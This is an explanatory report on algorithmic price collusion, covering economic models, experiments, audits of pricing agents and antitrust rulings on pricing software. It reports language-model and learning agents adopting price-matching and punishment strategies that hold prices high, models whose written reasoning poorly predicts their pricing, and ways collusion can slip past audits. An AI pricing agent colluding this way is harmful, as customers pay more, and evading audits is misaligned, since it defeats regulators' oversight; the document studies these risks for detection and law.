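With a delay of one period, A does earn 0.412 once. If it then returns to 1.925, B's program is still charging 1.66, so A earns only 0.201 in that period. A loses 0.136, more than the 0.074 it gained from the cut. If A stays at 1.66, both firms earn 0.045 less than before in every later period. A very small cut still pays, because profits hardly change near the monopoly price, but the gain is small. At a discount factor of 0.95, A would do best to hold its price at about 1.91.

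Matching deters price cuts because B's program will actually match them. Shoppers often take a promise to match any competitor's price as a sign of tough competition, but a competitor can infer from the same promise that a price cut will win no customers.

### Speed without threats

Brown and MacKay's earlier paper describes a mechanism that needs no threats or punishment. Suppose A's program can change its price every hour while B sets its price once a week. Whatever B charges, A's program soon moves to the price that earns A the most against it. If B raises its price, A raises its own by less, so B loses fewer customers than it would if A's price stayed the same. In the test market, B earns the most by charging 1.64, and A's most profitable response is 1.54. B then earns 0.237 and A earns 0.293, both more than the 0.223 each would earn under competition.

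The result holds only if the slower seller understands that the faster one will react, and if a higher price at one firm makes a higher price worthwhile at the other, as is usual for close substitutes. The effect grows with the share of customers who arrive after the faster firm has reacted.

Brown and MacKay found the same pattern among the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines in the US, whose prices they tracked from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change their prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. For identical products, the daily seller charged about 10 percent more than the fastest seller, and the weekly sellers about 30 percent more. Shipping costs did not explain the gaps, although differences between the retailers' customers might explain some of them. In a model fitted to these data, the retailers' technology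 raised average prices by 5 percent without requiring an agreement like the one between the poster sellers.

### Commitment to a rule

A fast pricing program can raise prices much further if its owner also leaves its rule unchanged. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by \$3. Such a rule can raise prices when only one seller runs it and the other knows about it, but when both sellers run undercutting rules, as on Amazon, prices quickly fall as low as they can go.

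Suppose A's program always charges 0.10 less than B in the test market. B will be the more expensive seller whatever it charges, so it gains very little by cutting its price. B's most profitable price is 1.965, which puts A at 1.865. B earns 0.287, A earns 0.384, and together they make almost as much as a full cartel would. A could earn more that day by dropping to about 1.68, but B would not charge 1.965 if it expected that. The scheme works only because A's program keeps to its rule, which economists call commitment.

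In their 2025 paper, Brown and MacKay work out the most profitable pricing rule for the faster firm. Their example has a competitive price of 1.00 and a monopoly price of 2.00. The faster firm's program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise switches at once to whatever price is most profitable for the firm. The rival charges 2.15 because it earns 0.76 that way and no other price would earn it more. The faster firm earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would get as an equal member of a cartel, and customers can end up worse off than under collusion. The rival in this model cares only about current profit, so it could never take part in an ordinary cartel. These figures assume instant reaction, a rule that never changes and a rival that understands it. Slower reactions or weaker commitment still raise prices, but by less.

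A firm may not need to react to its rival's prices to keep prices high. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), prices can end up near the monopoly level when one seller uses a learning algorithm with a standard guarantee that it will earn about as much over time as the best single price would have. The other seller only has to choose a reasonably profitable strategy against that algorithm, and this strategy can ignore the algorithm's prices completely.

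### When rivals can read each other's rules

Salcedo (2016) claims in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* that pricing algorithms make collusion inevitable under certain conditions. In the paper's model, two identical firms each choose a program, learn the other's program over time, and can revise their own at random moments. Once both have had a chance to revise, their joint profit is almost certain to be close to the monopoly profit.

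In a simple example, two firms each choose between a high and a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 1. If they differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Suppose B's program always charges the low price and A can now revise its own. A loses nothing by switching to a price-matching program, which would also charge the low price and earn 1. But when B next revises, it sees that A will match its price, so B would earn 1 by staying low or 2 by going high. B goes high with a matching program of its own, and neither firm then wants to change. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, prove that sellers who revise rarely enough must end up at this high-price outcome.

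Lamba and Zhuk (2022) calculate in *Pricing with algorithms* that, at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, even a moderate version of "rarely enough" means revising the program about once in 20 years. With five revisions a year, many other outcomes become stable, including competition. They recover a weaker result by assuming that each seller looks only at the rival's current program, not its history. Both sellers then earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. When there are just two prices and profits take a standard form, monopoly pricing is the only outcome. They defend the assumption by arguing that the alternatives are contrived. Keeping prices competitive can take a long and irregular sequence of programs, in one case with the same program chosen 13 times in a row. That seems a fair defence, but it rests on a judgement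 about how sellers behave that no experiment supports.

Calvano and colleagues raised another objection in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, an early version of their 2020 paper. Salcedo's result requires each program to "decode" the other while the other stays unchanged, and they doubt that this happens in practice. The objection is strong against Salcedo's model, where programs can be complicated, but weaker against a simple rule that sets the next price based only on the rival's last price, because the rival can uncover such a rule by trying each price once and seeing the response.

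### What people choose when they write the rules

These theories assume that sellers work out the best rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested what ordinary people do. In December 2025 they recruited 966 participants online, paired them and had them build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Each participant picked a starting price, one rule for periods when they held the Buy Box and another for periods when they didn't. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, there were no costs, and one unit sold per period. The two programs then took turns changing their prices for 50 periods while the participants could only watch. Each pair played five times and could rewrite their rules between games.

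The dashboard allowed 67,068 programs. The researchers computed how each fared against every other and found that any price from 2 to 10 could be stable. To hold a price above 2, both sellers can keep their price while they have the Buy Box and copy the rival's price after losing it. At a price of 10, each earns 5 per period on average. A seller whose program cuts to 9 in the second period earns 9 once, but the rival then matches, and both average 4.5 for the remaining 48 periods. The seller that cut gains 4 in the second period but loses a total of 24 over the rest. Sellers who knew when the game would end would normally cut in the last period, then in the one before, and so on back to the start. These programs could not tell one period from another, so they could not time a cut for the last period.

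Participants saw one of six versions of the dashboard:

| What the dashboard added | Average price | Programs that matched the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 | 8% |
| A chatbot with neutral advice | 3.52 | 7% |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12% |
| The warning and a chatbot that favoured cooperation | 4.15 | 7% |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 23% |
| Advice to use a matching rule and start at 10, with a button for it | 5.28 | 40% |

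The average price stayed well below 10 even when participants had a button that would have given both sellers the maximum profit. Most participants built other rules, and a matching rule paired with an undercutting rule lowers its price too. Starting prices account for much of the variation. Once the researchers adjusted for the lower of the two starting prices in each pair, none of the dashboard versions differed significantly from the plain one. A program can hold a high price, but two strangers still have to start at the same one, and the button helped mainly by suggesting what that price should be.

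Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how much the effect depended on both sellers getting the same advice by running programs from the first game against programs from the plain dashboard. Programs built with the button still raised the price, but only by 0.63, about a third of the original effect.

The researchers gave the same task to several open language models. Those with reasoning switched on mostly chose matching rules with high starting prices, without needing a button. In a small test of 15 pairs of such models, some with two different ones, prices averaged 5.20. Llama 3.3, an older model without a reasoning mode, set lower prices than people using the plain dashboard did.

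### When better forecasts make cheating more tempting

Software also predicts demand, which can work against a cartel. The OECD notes that a firm gains most from cheating when demand is high and the punishment will fall in quieter times, but it judged that algorithms would not change this. Miklós-Thal and Tucker disagree in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019). In their model, better forecasts let colluding firms fit their prices to demand, but also let each firm see when a price cut would be most profitable. Overall, better forecasting can lower prices and leave customers better off.

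If a firm's software predicts twice the usual number of customers for the coming period and normal demand afterwards, the gain from cheating doubles while the later loss stays the same. In the test market with permanent punishment, this raises the discount factor needed to hold the monopoly price from 0.39 to 0.56. The cartel could charge less in busy periods, which makes cheating less attractive but gives up some profit.

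Two firms that reprice every day can still easily meet the 0.56 threshold. Forecasts threaten a cartel more when it has many members, or when the busy period ends before anyone can respond. One repricing company advertises that its program reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. Against a rival that fast, a cheating firm would have very little time to profit, even if it perfectly predicted a rush of customers.

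## How can one tell a cartel from high prices that nobody enforces?

Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price may be using price-matching rules that make a price cut unprofitable. Or each may be adding a fixed markup to its cost without looking at the other, misjudging what customers would do at a lower price, or using a program that tried price cuts too rarely to learn their value. Customers lose the same amount either way, but a price that nobody enforces lasts only until one seller notices that a cut would raise its profit.

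### What an investigator has to show

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, distinguishes high prices from collusion using the example of firms that lobby the government for a minimum price. If they succeed, customers overpay even though the firms haven't colluded. Like Calvano and colleagues, Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for lowering it. Harrington compares such a scheme to a contract that no court will enforce, so each firm must find it in its own interest to comply and to punish firms that don't.

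To prove collusion in this sense, an investigator has to know how a firm would have responded if its rival had cut its price. Price records seldom show this, because firms rarely cut their prices when the threat of punishment works. Even a visible response to a cut proves little, since a firm with no interest in colluding also lowers its price when a rival does. Suppose a rival in the two-firm test market cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.73. A firm that only maximises its current profit would lower its own price from 1.66 to 1.59, a cut about 40 percent as large as its rival's.

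Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in ordinary price records by measuring how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu repeated the measurement with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and made current profit its only goal. That agent had no reason to punish anyone, yet its price still moved by 0.21 for each unit of change in its rival's previous price.

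### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's audit, from October 2026, creates the missing price cut artificially:

1. The auditor lets two agents compete for a while, then saves the market, both agents' histories and notes, and the random numbers that will drive their later choices.
2. The auditor makes a copy and forces one agent in it to cut its price for a single period, either by 10 percent or to the price that earns it the most that period. Both versions then continue.
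3. The auditor compares the rival's next price in the two versions and divides the difference by the size of the cut. If both agents charged 1.81 and the forced price was 1.63, a rival that then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original has a response of 1.
4. The auditor compares this response with that of a firm maximising current profit, which is between 0.29 and 0.44 depending on the prices and the size of the cut. The auditor also adds up the cheating agent's profit over the next several periods to see whether the cut paid.

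Tran and Yu normally call a rival a punisher only if its response to a price cut exceeds that baseline and the cut is unprofitable. They don't consider whether the rival meant to punish, so a rule that simply copies the other firm's price can count as a punisher.

Saving the random numbers matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With models on the researchers' own servers, two untouched copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls. With OpenAI's models, which the researchers reached over the internet, the figure was 23 to 45 percent, so those results are noisier.

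Tran and Yu use two further checks to catch false alarms. They run agents that have no reason to collude, such as ones told to care only about the current period. They also multiply every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched currency. A firm that responds to its market would then charge ten times as much, while one that prices by fixed habit would not.

### Who punished

The audit detected the agents that were known to punish. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was told to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 times the size of the cut, and cheating lost money. Q-learning programs in the standard market had a response 1.3 times the size of the cut, and cheating was again unprofitable. This supports Calvano and colleagues' view that their programs had learned to deter price cuts.

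Q-learning programs in a trading market also made large profits, but when one trader deviated, its rival did not respond. The deviating trader gained 23 percent of a period's competitive profit. Tran and Yu attribute the large profits to the learning bias that Dou and colleagues described.

Of nine language models given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, fully matching a 10 percent cut when run at a high reasoning setting with the prompt from Fish and colleagues. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Qwen3-32B also followed cuts by more than a profit-maximising firm would, but this was probably not punishment, because a version that placed no weight on future profits did the same. The open models also had pricing habits tied to the currency unit. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt,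 multiplying prices by ten shifted their price index in six of seven cases.

The models' written responses poorly predicted their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of theirs but never retaliated.

### Equal profits, different threats

Tran and Yu's most useful comparison is between two agents that they trained from the same model, Qwen3-0.6B. They rewarded it for prices that led to higher profits in the current and later periods. One version trained against a program that copied its last price, and learned that undercutting was pointless. The other trained against a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods, and learned to match the cuts. Each version then competed against a copy of itself:

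| | Trained against a price matcher | Trained against a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit, relative to competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10 percent cut | None | Full match |
| Cheat's gain, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charged 2.00 in nearly every period, so their price records don't distinguish them. Agents in the first pair behaved as if somebody would punish them, although neither would have punished the other. Agents in the second pair did enforce the price, though nobody had trained them to run a cartel.

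That enforcement was fragile. The price of 2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price, so both firms earn a little more if they both charge 1.90. A firm therefore gains from a 5 percent cut even if its rival matches it. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its high price, and two of those four did so narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be from 14 to 79 percent.

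None of the language models discovered the price war that would have stopped the cheater. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried one between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut, too rarely to learn from it. Matching the rival's last price was easier to discover, since the model only had to copy it from the prompt. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

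These results come mostly from small models. Tran and Yu trained Llama-3.2-1B and models from the Qwen3 family, all with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The prompted models included open ones with up to 120 billion parameters, but GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they audited at high reasoning effort. They did not test other companies' leading models or agents that can use tools. A stronger model might try a price war without training, so the low count of punishers is weak evidence of how the models firms could buy today would behave.

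The auditor also needs working copies of both agents, including their notes, and a way to simulate how customers respond. Even then, an agent that punishes only repeated price cuts would pass, because the test forces a cut for just one period.

### Drawing a map of a pricing program

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a test that needs neither customers nor a running market (*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, 2026). The auditor takes a snapshot of each firm's program and checks what price it would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. The results form a map with an arrow from each pair of prices to the next pair.

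For example, under the win-stay, lose-shift rule from the two-price market, "both high" leads back to itself, and every other route to it passes through the punishment, "both low". If both programs always charge the competitive price, all four states lead directly to "both low", without an intermediate punishment.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this pattern in two main ways. First, they find the busiest intermediate state and count the states that reach the final price through it, including that state. The count is three for win-stay, lose-shift and one for the competitive pair. Second, they count the states that lead directly to the final price. There are two for win-stay, lose-shift and four for the competitive pair.

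These measures were derived from a three-price market whose 101 equilibria were all known, then tested on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices each. Both measures correlated with the collusion index, at 0.67 for the busiest state and −0.67 for direct routes. In the most collusive pairs, typically 223 of 224 states returned through the same state. Pairing programs with unfamiliar partners lowered the average index from 0.65 to 0.14, and both measures still correlated with the index across the old and new pairs.

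A correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation between runs, which is too little to convict anyone. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer the map as a screen and give no cutoff. The map's shape also doesn't show whether the final price is high, and a bottleneck may have an innocent operational cause.

The method misses the grim trigger. No route leads back to the high price after a cut, so that price is disconnected from the rest of the map, which looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price market that looked competitive, 27 were of this kind. This gap would be serious if learning algorithms used grim triggers, but Calvano and colleagues never saw one do so.

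An authority would need permission to query the program, but it would not need the source code, training data or sales figures. It would also have to check that the program it queried is the one setting prices. The number of questions grows quickly with the program's memory. If two firms each choose among fifteen prices, a program that remembers one period has 225 possible states, and one that remembers two periods has 50,625. A language-model agent that reads 100 periods of prices and its own notes has too many states to list, so an auditor would have to test a sample of them.

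### Checking the seller's own records

A third approach leaves punishment aside and looks for profit that a seller passed up. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat a seller as plausibly non-colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable ones given what rivals charged at the time. They measure the shortfall as calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

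Here $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, $c$ is the unit cost, and $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold at price $p$ that period. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, for instance every 1.925 with 1.66. In the test market, that replacement would earn a cartel member 0.074 more per period, so its regret is at least that much. A competitive seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

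The rule has to allow a different replacement for each price, because comparing the seller's earnings only with what its best single price would have earned can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. The seller could not have earned more by charging every customer the same price, but it could have by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

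To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues estimate this from the seller's price experiments. The pricing program logs each price, the resulting sales and the probability of picking that price. If it picks a price 2 percent of the time, each sale at that price counts fifty times in the estimate. The auditor needs this log and a plausible range for the seller's cost, but doesn't need source code or anything from rivals.

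The original method works only if the program has some chance of choosing each price in every period, which many sellers would refuse to allow. A shop may never want to charge 3.00 instead of 2.99, for example. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. If the log has no data on a price, the auditor assumes whatever sales would make the seller look worst while still fitting the data. A seller that never experiments will therefore struggle to pass the audit.

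Passing the test is good evidence against a cartel if the auditor knows the seller's costs, but failing it is much weaker evidence for one. Both pairs of agents that Tran and Yu trained would fail, because either agent could have earned more in any period by cutting its price, whether or not its rival would have punished the cut. Two firms that had merely made the same mistake about demand would also fail.

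A seller can also fail the test because it anticipates its rival's response. In Brown and MacKay's account of a slow seller facing a fast one, the slow seller charges 1.64 because it knows its rival will raise its price too. If the rival's price were held fixed, the slow seller could have earned about 0.017 more per period, so it fails even though nobody threatened it. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence and classify such outcomes as collusion. Harrington's definition would not, since it requires a punishment.

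A cartel can escape detection when the auditor is unsure of its members' costs, because a seller passes if its prices make sense for at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. In the test market, a cost of about 1.53 would make the monopoly price of 1.925 the best response to a rival charging the same. A cartel member whose true cost is 1 could therefore pass if the auditor considered 1.53 plausible. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor's cost range was narrow, but their measured regret became low when the range extended far beyond the true cost.

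### Petrol stations in Germany

Nobody has published results from any of these tests on programs that real competitors use. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had the prices but had to infer which stations used the software.

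Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarize how the team identified adopters. The team looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. It counted a station as an adopter if the largest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met the test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

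Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may have subsidised the software. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. That estimate would be too high if brands that introduced the software also raised prices centrally for other reasons.

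The comparison between local markets is more informative. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase in margins, which makes it unlikely that the software was simply better at predicting demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The size of that increase is uncertain. Clark and Ershov estimate almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station adopted it, MSI's 2024 notice of a talk by Ershov gives 30 percent, and Bichler and colleagues cite 28 percent for markets with two stations.

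An earlier draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. The draft identified adopters from three habits, rather than the four used in the later version, and counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters, so the delay may depend on the method.

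The researchers read the delay as the programs learning not to compete. A delay fits that explanation better than it fits a setting that raised prices from the first day. But Calvano's programs would have needed about 97 years of hourly pricing to learn this. Software vendors say they first train their programs on past data, which could shorten the process. Managers or vendors may also have changed the settings during that year.

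Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut. This is the closest thing to punishment in the data. Part of the result may come from the method, because the researchers used faster responses to competitors to identify adopters. However, the stations did not become more likely to respond to price increases, and faster software alone would probably speed up both responses.

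Brown and MacKay's speed advantage fits poorly, because one fast seller should be enough to raise prices, and margins did not change when only one station adopted a pricing program. Shared learning errors are harder to rule out, because programs that experiment too little, or misjudge demand because their prices move together, could also raise margins only where every competitor uses one. Distinguishing these errors from punishment would require a forced or at least random price cut, and the stations' ordinary price changes were not forced or random.

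The researchers also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same program. Two stations with the same vendor might have had matching prices because the vendor pooled their data, even if neither program had learned to punish anyone.

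## What does the law count as an agreement, and how have courts treated pricing software?

Whether competing petrol stations bought their pricing software from the same vendor can decide a court case, even though it makes no difference to drivers. American and European law both let a firm charge whatever it likes as long as it decides alone, but forbid competitors to fix prices together. Judges worked out what counts as "together" in disputes over cinema tickets, cigarettes and wood pulp, long before anyone sold pricing software.

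### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read the three nouns as a single requirement that at least two independent parties agreed on something. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on hotel software, lists the phrases judges use for such an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement can exist without a document or spoken words, but these phrases all describe what people had in mind.

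The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. For most agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm against the benefits. Price fixing among competitors is illegal per se, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition. The plaintiff's main task is therefore to prove that the agreement exists.

Firms that keep their prices high only by watching each other have not made an agreement under US law. Courts call this conduct conscious parallelism, or tacit collusion. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett accused its rival Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to force Liggett to raise the price of its own generics. Liggett lost, and the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful", even where the firms in effect share monopoly power. Two sellers in the test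 market that hold the price at 1.925 because each would punish a cut by the other are colluding in the economic sense, but those facts alone do not break US law.

One practical reason for this tolerance is that a court can order managers to stop meeting but can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Judges also thought that tacit collusion was difficult. According to *Brooke Group*, firms that don't talk have to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals", which rivals can misread. The price wars among Melbourne's petrol retailers support this view. The Third Circuit believes that software removes the difficulty and also escapes the usual methods of detection. That is too broad, since some language-model sellers in the experiments never settled on a price. But fast monitoring does remove part of the difficulty the Supreme Court was relying on.

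Plaintiffs rarely have a recording of the conspirators, so courts let them prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough, so plaintiffs also need "plus factors", meaning further evidence from which a court may infer an agreement. The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

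The first two kinds of evidence don't help much in a market with few sellers. Every firm there would like higher prices, and a firm that expects retaliation has its own reason not to cut them. The Third Circuit has held that in such markets these two factors may show only that the firms are interdependent. In *Valspar v. DuPont* (2017), it ruled against a paint maker whose suppliers of white pigment had announced parallel price increases 31 times. The plaintiff then depends on the third kind of evidence, but firms whose programs do all the monitoring and responding to rivals' prices hold no calls or meetings that would produce it.

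The plaintiff must also survive a motion to dismiss before discovery, the stage at which defendants have to hand over documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The complaint relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out, and the Supreme Court rejected it because each company had its own reasons to do so. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, but it need not show that one is probable. The Court wanted to spare defendants the expense of discovery in weak cases.

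This order is a problem in cases about pricing software. Audits that could distinguish punishment from a shared mistake require the programs or their logs, which a plaintiff usually gets to see only after plausibly alleging an agreement without them.

### An invitation that every rival receives

In 1934 the manager of two Texan cinema chains, Interstate Circuit and Texas Consolidated, sent the same letter to eight film distributors. It named all eight as addressees, so each knew the others had received it. The manager said the chains would keep showing the distributors' films on the existing terms only if the distributors imposed two conditions on the cheaper cinemas that showed the films later. Those cinemas would have to charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and could not show the films in double features.

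Nobody produced direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but they all complied with it in at least some of the cities. A distributor that complied alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the other seven, but all eight could earn more if they all complied.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired. It was enough that they knew "that concerted action was contemplated and invited" and then took part. The Court also held it against them that they had not called as witnesses the executives who made the decision.

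Each distributor could see the whole plan, knew that the others could see it, and departed sharply from its past practice, which was risky unless the others did the same. Under this case, courts can therefore find an agreement even if the competitors never talked to each other, although here a person wrote the plan and people accepted it.

A vendor that pitches the same pricing program to every hotel in a city is in some ways like the manager in Texas. The US Justice Department has argued that such a pitch can be an invitation to act together, and that rivals accept it by signing up. The comparison is weaker if the vendor says "Our forecasts are better than yours," which gives a hotel a reason to buy the program whatever its rivals do. A vendor that says "Prices will rise once all of you use it" comes much closer to the Texan letter.

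### What European and British law adds

European Union law reaches further because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice explained the difference in a 1999 ruling on Anic, a chemicals firm that had belonged to a cartel in the plastic polypropylene. Firms reach an agreement when they express a joint intention to behave in a particular way on the market. They engage in a concerted practice when, without reaching an agreement, they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The court added that the two differ only in intensity and form.

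A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or what it expects them to do. But it must not have direct or indirect contact with them that serves to influence their conduct or disclose its own plans, if the aim or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. Once an authority has shown such contact, the court presumes that a firm that stays in the market uses what it learned, unless the firm proves otherwise. If the contact's purpose was to restrict competition, the authority doesn't have to show any effect on prices.

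If a retailer hears from a rival what the rival will charge next month and says nothing, it risks liability in Europe, because it will find it hard to prove that it ignored the information. An American court would still ask whether the retailer had committed itself to anything. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words as Article 101, and British courts generally follow European rulings from before 2021.

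Without contact between firms, a European authority has little evidence of an agreement. In 1984 the European Commission found that about 40 producers of wood pulp, the raw material for paper, had coordinated their prices. The producers announced prices in advance every quarter, often almost simultaneously and at the same level. Outside experts appointed by the Court of Justice found that the market's structure explained this pattern better than a conspiracy did. Buyers dealt with several producers and passed price information between them, and the trade press also spread it.

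In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that the producers' announcements to customers did not by themselves infringe the treaty, because a producer making one could not be sure what the others would do. It also held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. An authority with only price records would struggle to meet that standard against pricing software, because it would have to rule out shared learning errors, a common response to costs and lawful price matching. Even the German petrol study could not fully rule these out.

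The Court of Justice applied these rules to an online platform in *Eturas* (2016). Travel agencies in Lithuania sold trips through a shared booking system, E-TURAS. In 2009 the system's administrator told them through the system's mailbox that it would limit online discounts to 3 percent. The software then capped discounts at that level, and an agency could offer more only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the platform's owner and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

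The court refused to presume that an agency had read the message just because the administrator had sent it. A national court could infer that the agency had read it from the fact that it was sent and other evidence, as long as the agency had a chance to show that it hadn't received or opened the message. An agency that knew about the cap was presumed to have joined the practice unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the scheme to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the cap.

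This goes further than the Texan cinema case, where the film distributors had to write the new conditions into their contracts. A travel agency could join a cartel by reading a message and leaving its settings alone, because the software put the agreement into effect. But a person still sent that message to a group of competitors, who could each work out that the others had received it.

### Las Vegas

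Both US appeals rulings on pricing software concern products from one vendor, Cendyn. Its program GuestRev is part of a suite named Rainmaker, after the company that developed it. Each hotel supplies its own prices and bookings, and GuestRev recommends a price for that hotel's rooms at least once a day. A hotel can also set the program to enter the recommended prices into its booking system automatically.

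Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and several hotel owners. Their first claim was that the owners had formed a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) agree with each other through a common partner (the hub). Courts call the agreement among the spokes the rim, and without it there is no price-fixing agreement between competitors. The trial judge found no plausible rim and dismissed the claim. On appeal, the guests pursued only their second claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices.

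The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim on 15 August 2025. Judge Bea (2025) wrote in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* that hotels would plainly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. But an ordinary licence requires a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, and doesn't restrict what the hotel charges for a room. The hotels had also bought their licences at different times over a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004.

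To show why a common adviser doesn't necessarily harm competition, Bea imagined a firm that researches what visitors to the Strip want. Several hotels hire the firm, learn that guests like to sleep late, and start charging extra for late check-out. Prices go up and the hotels offer much the same thing, but each still wants to win guests from the others. A rule against sharing an adviser would force some hotels to use a worse one.

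The example is persuasive for research but less so for a program that recommends the price itself. A hotel that buys the same advice as its rivals may want to compete just as much but have fewer chances to, as in Jo and colleagues' model of programs that make the same mistakes. Even so, a harmful effect is not an agreement, and the guests had stopped claiming that the hotels had an agreement.

Bea limited the ruling in footnotes. The analysis might change if Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. A hotel's freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect it if the hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party, a question that will matter more as firms stop reviewing their software's prices.

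The Justice Department had filed a brief in the case, and Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* noted how far the ruling departed from the department's tougher view of pricing algorithms. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 20 April 2026, but that refusal does not endorse it or bind other appeals courts.

### Atlantic City

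Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, brought a similar case over the same software suite and kept the hub-and-spoke claim. The trial judge dismissed it in 2024, largely following the trial court in Nevada. The hotels had adopted the software over a span of 14 years, they could override its prices, and the judge saw no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed that decision. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage judges must treat the complaint's factual claims as true, so everything that follows about the hotels and Cendyn is alleged and has not yet been proved.

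The guests alleged that the software continuously analysed each hotel's private prices and bookings alongside those of its competitors. Each hotel knew that its recommended prices drew on all the hotels' data, and that the other hotels knew this too. Cendyn had told the hotels that prices would be significantly higher if they all used the platform. A former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

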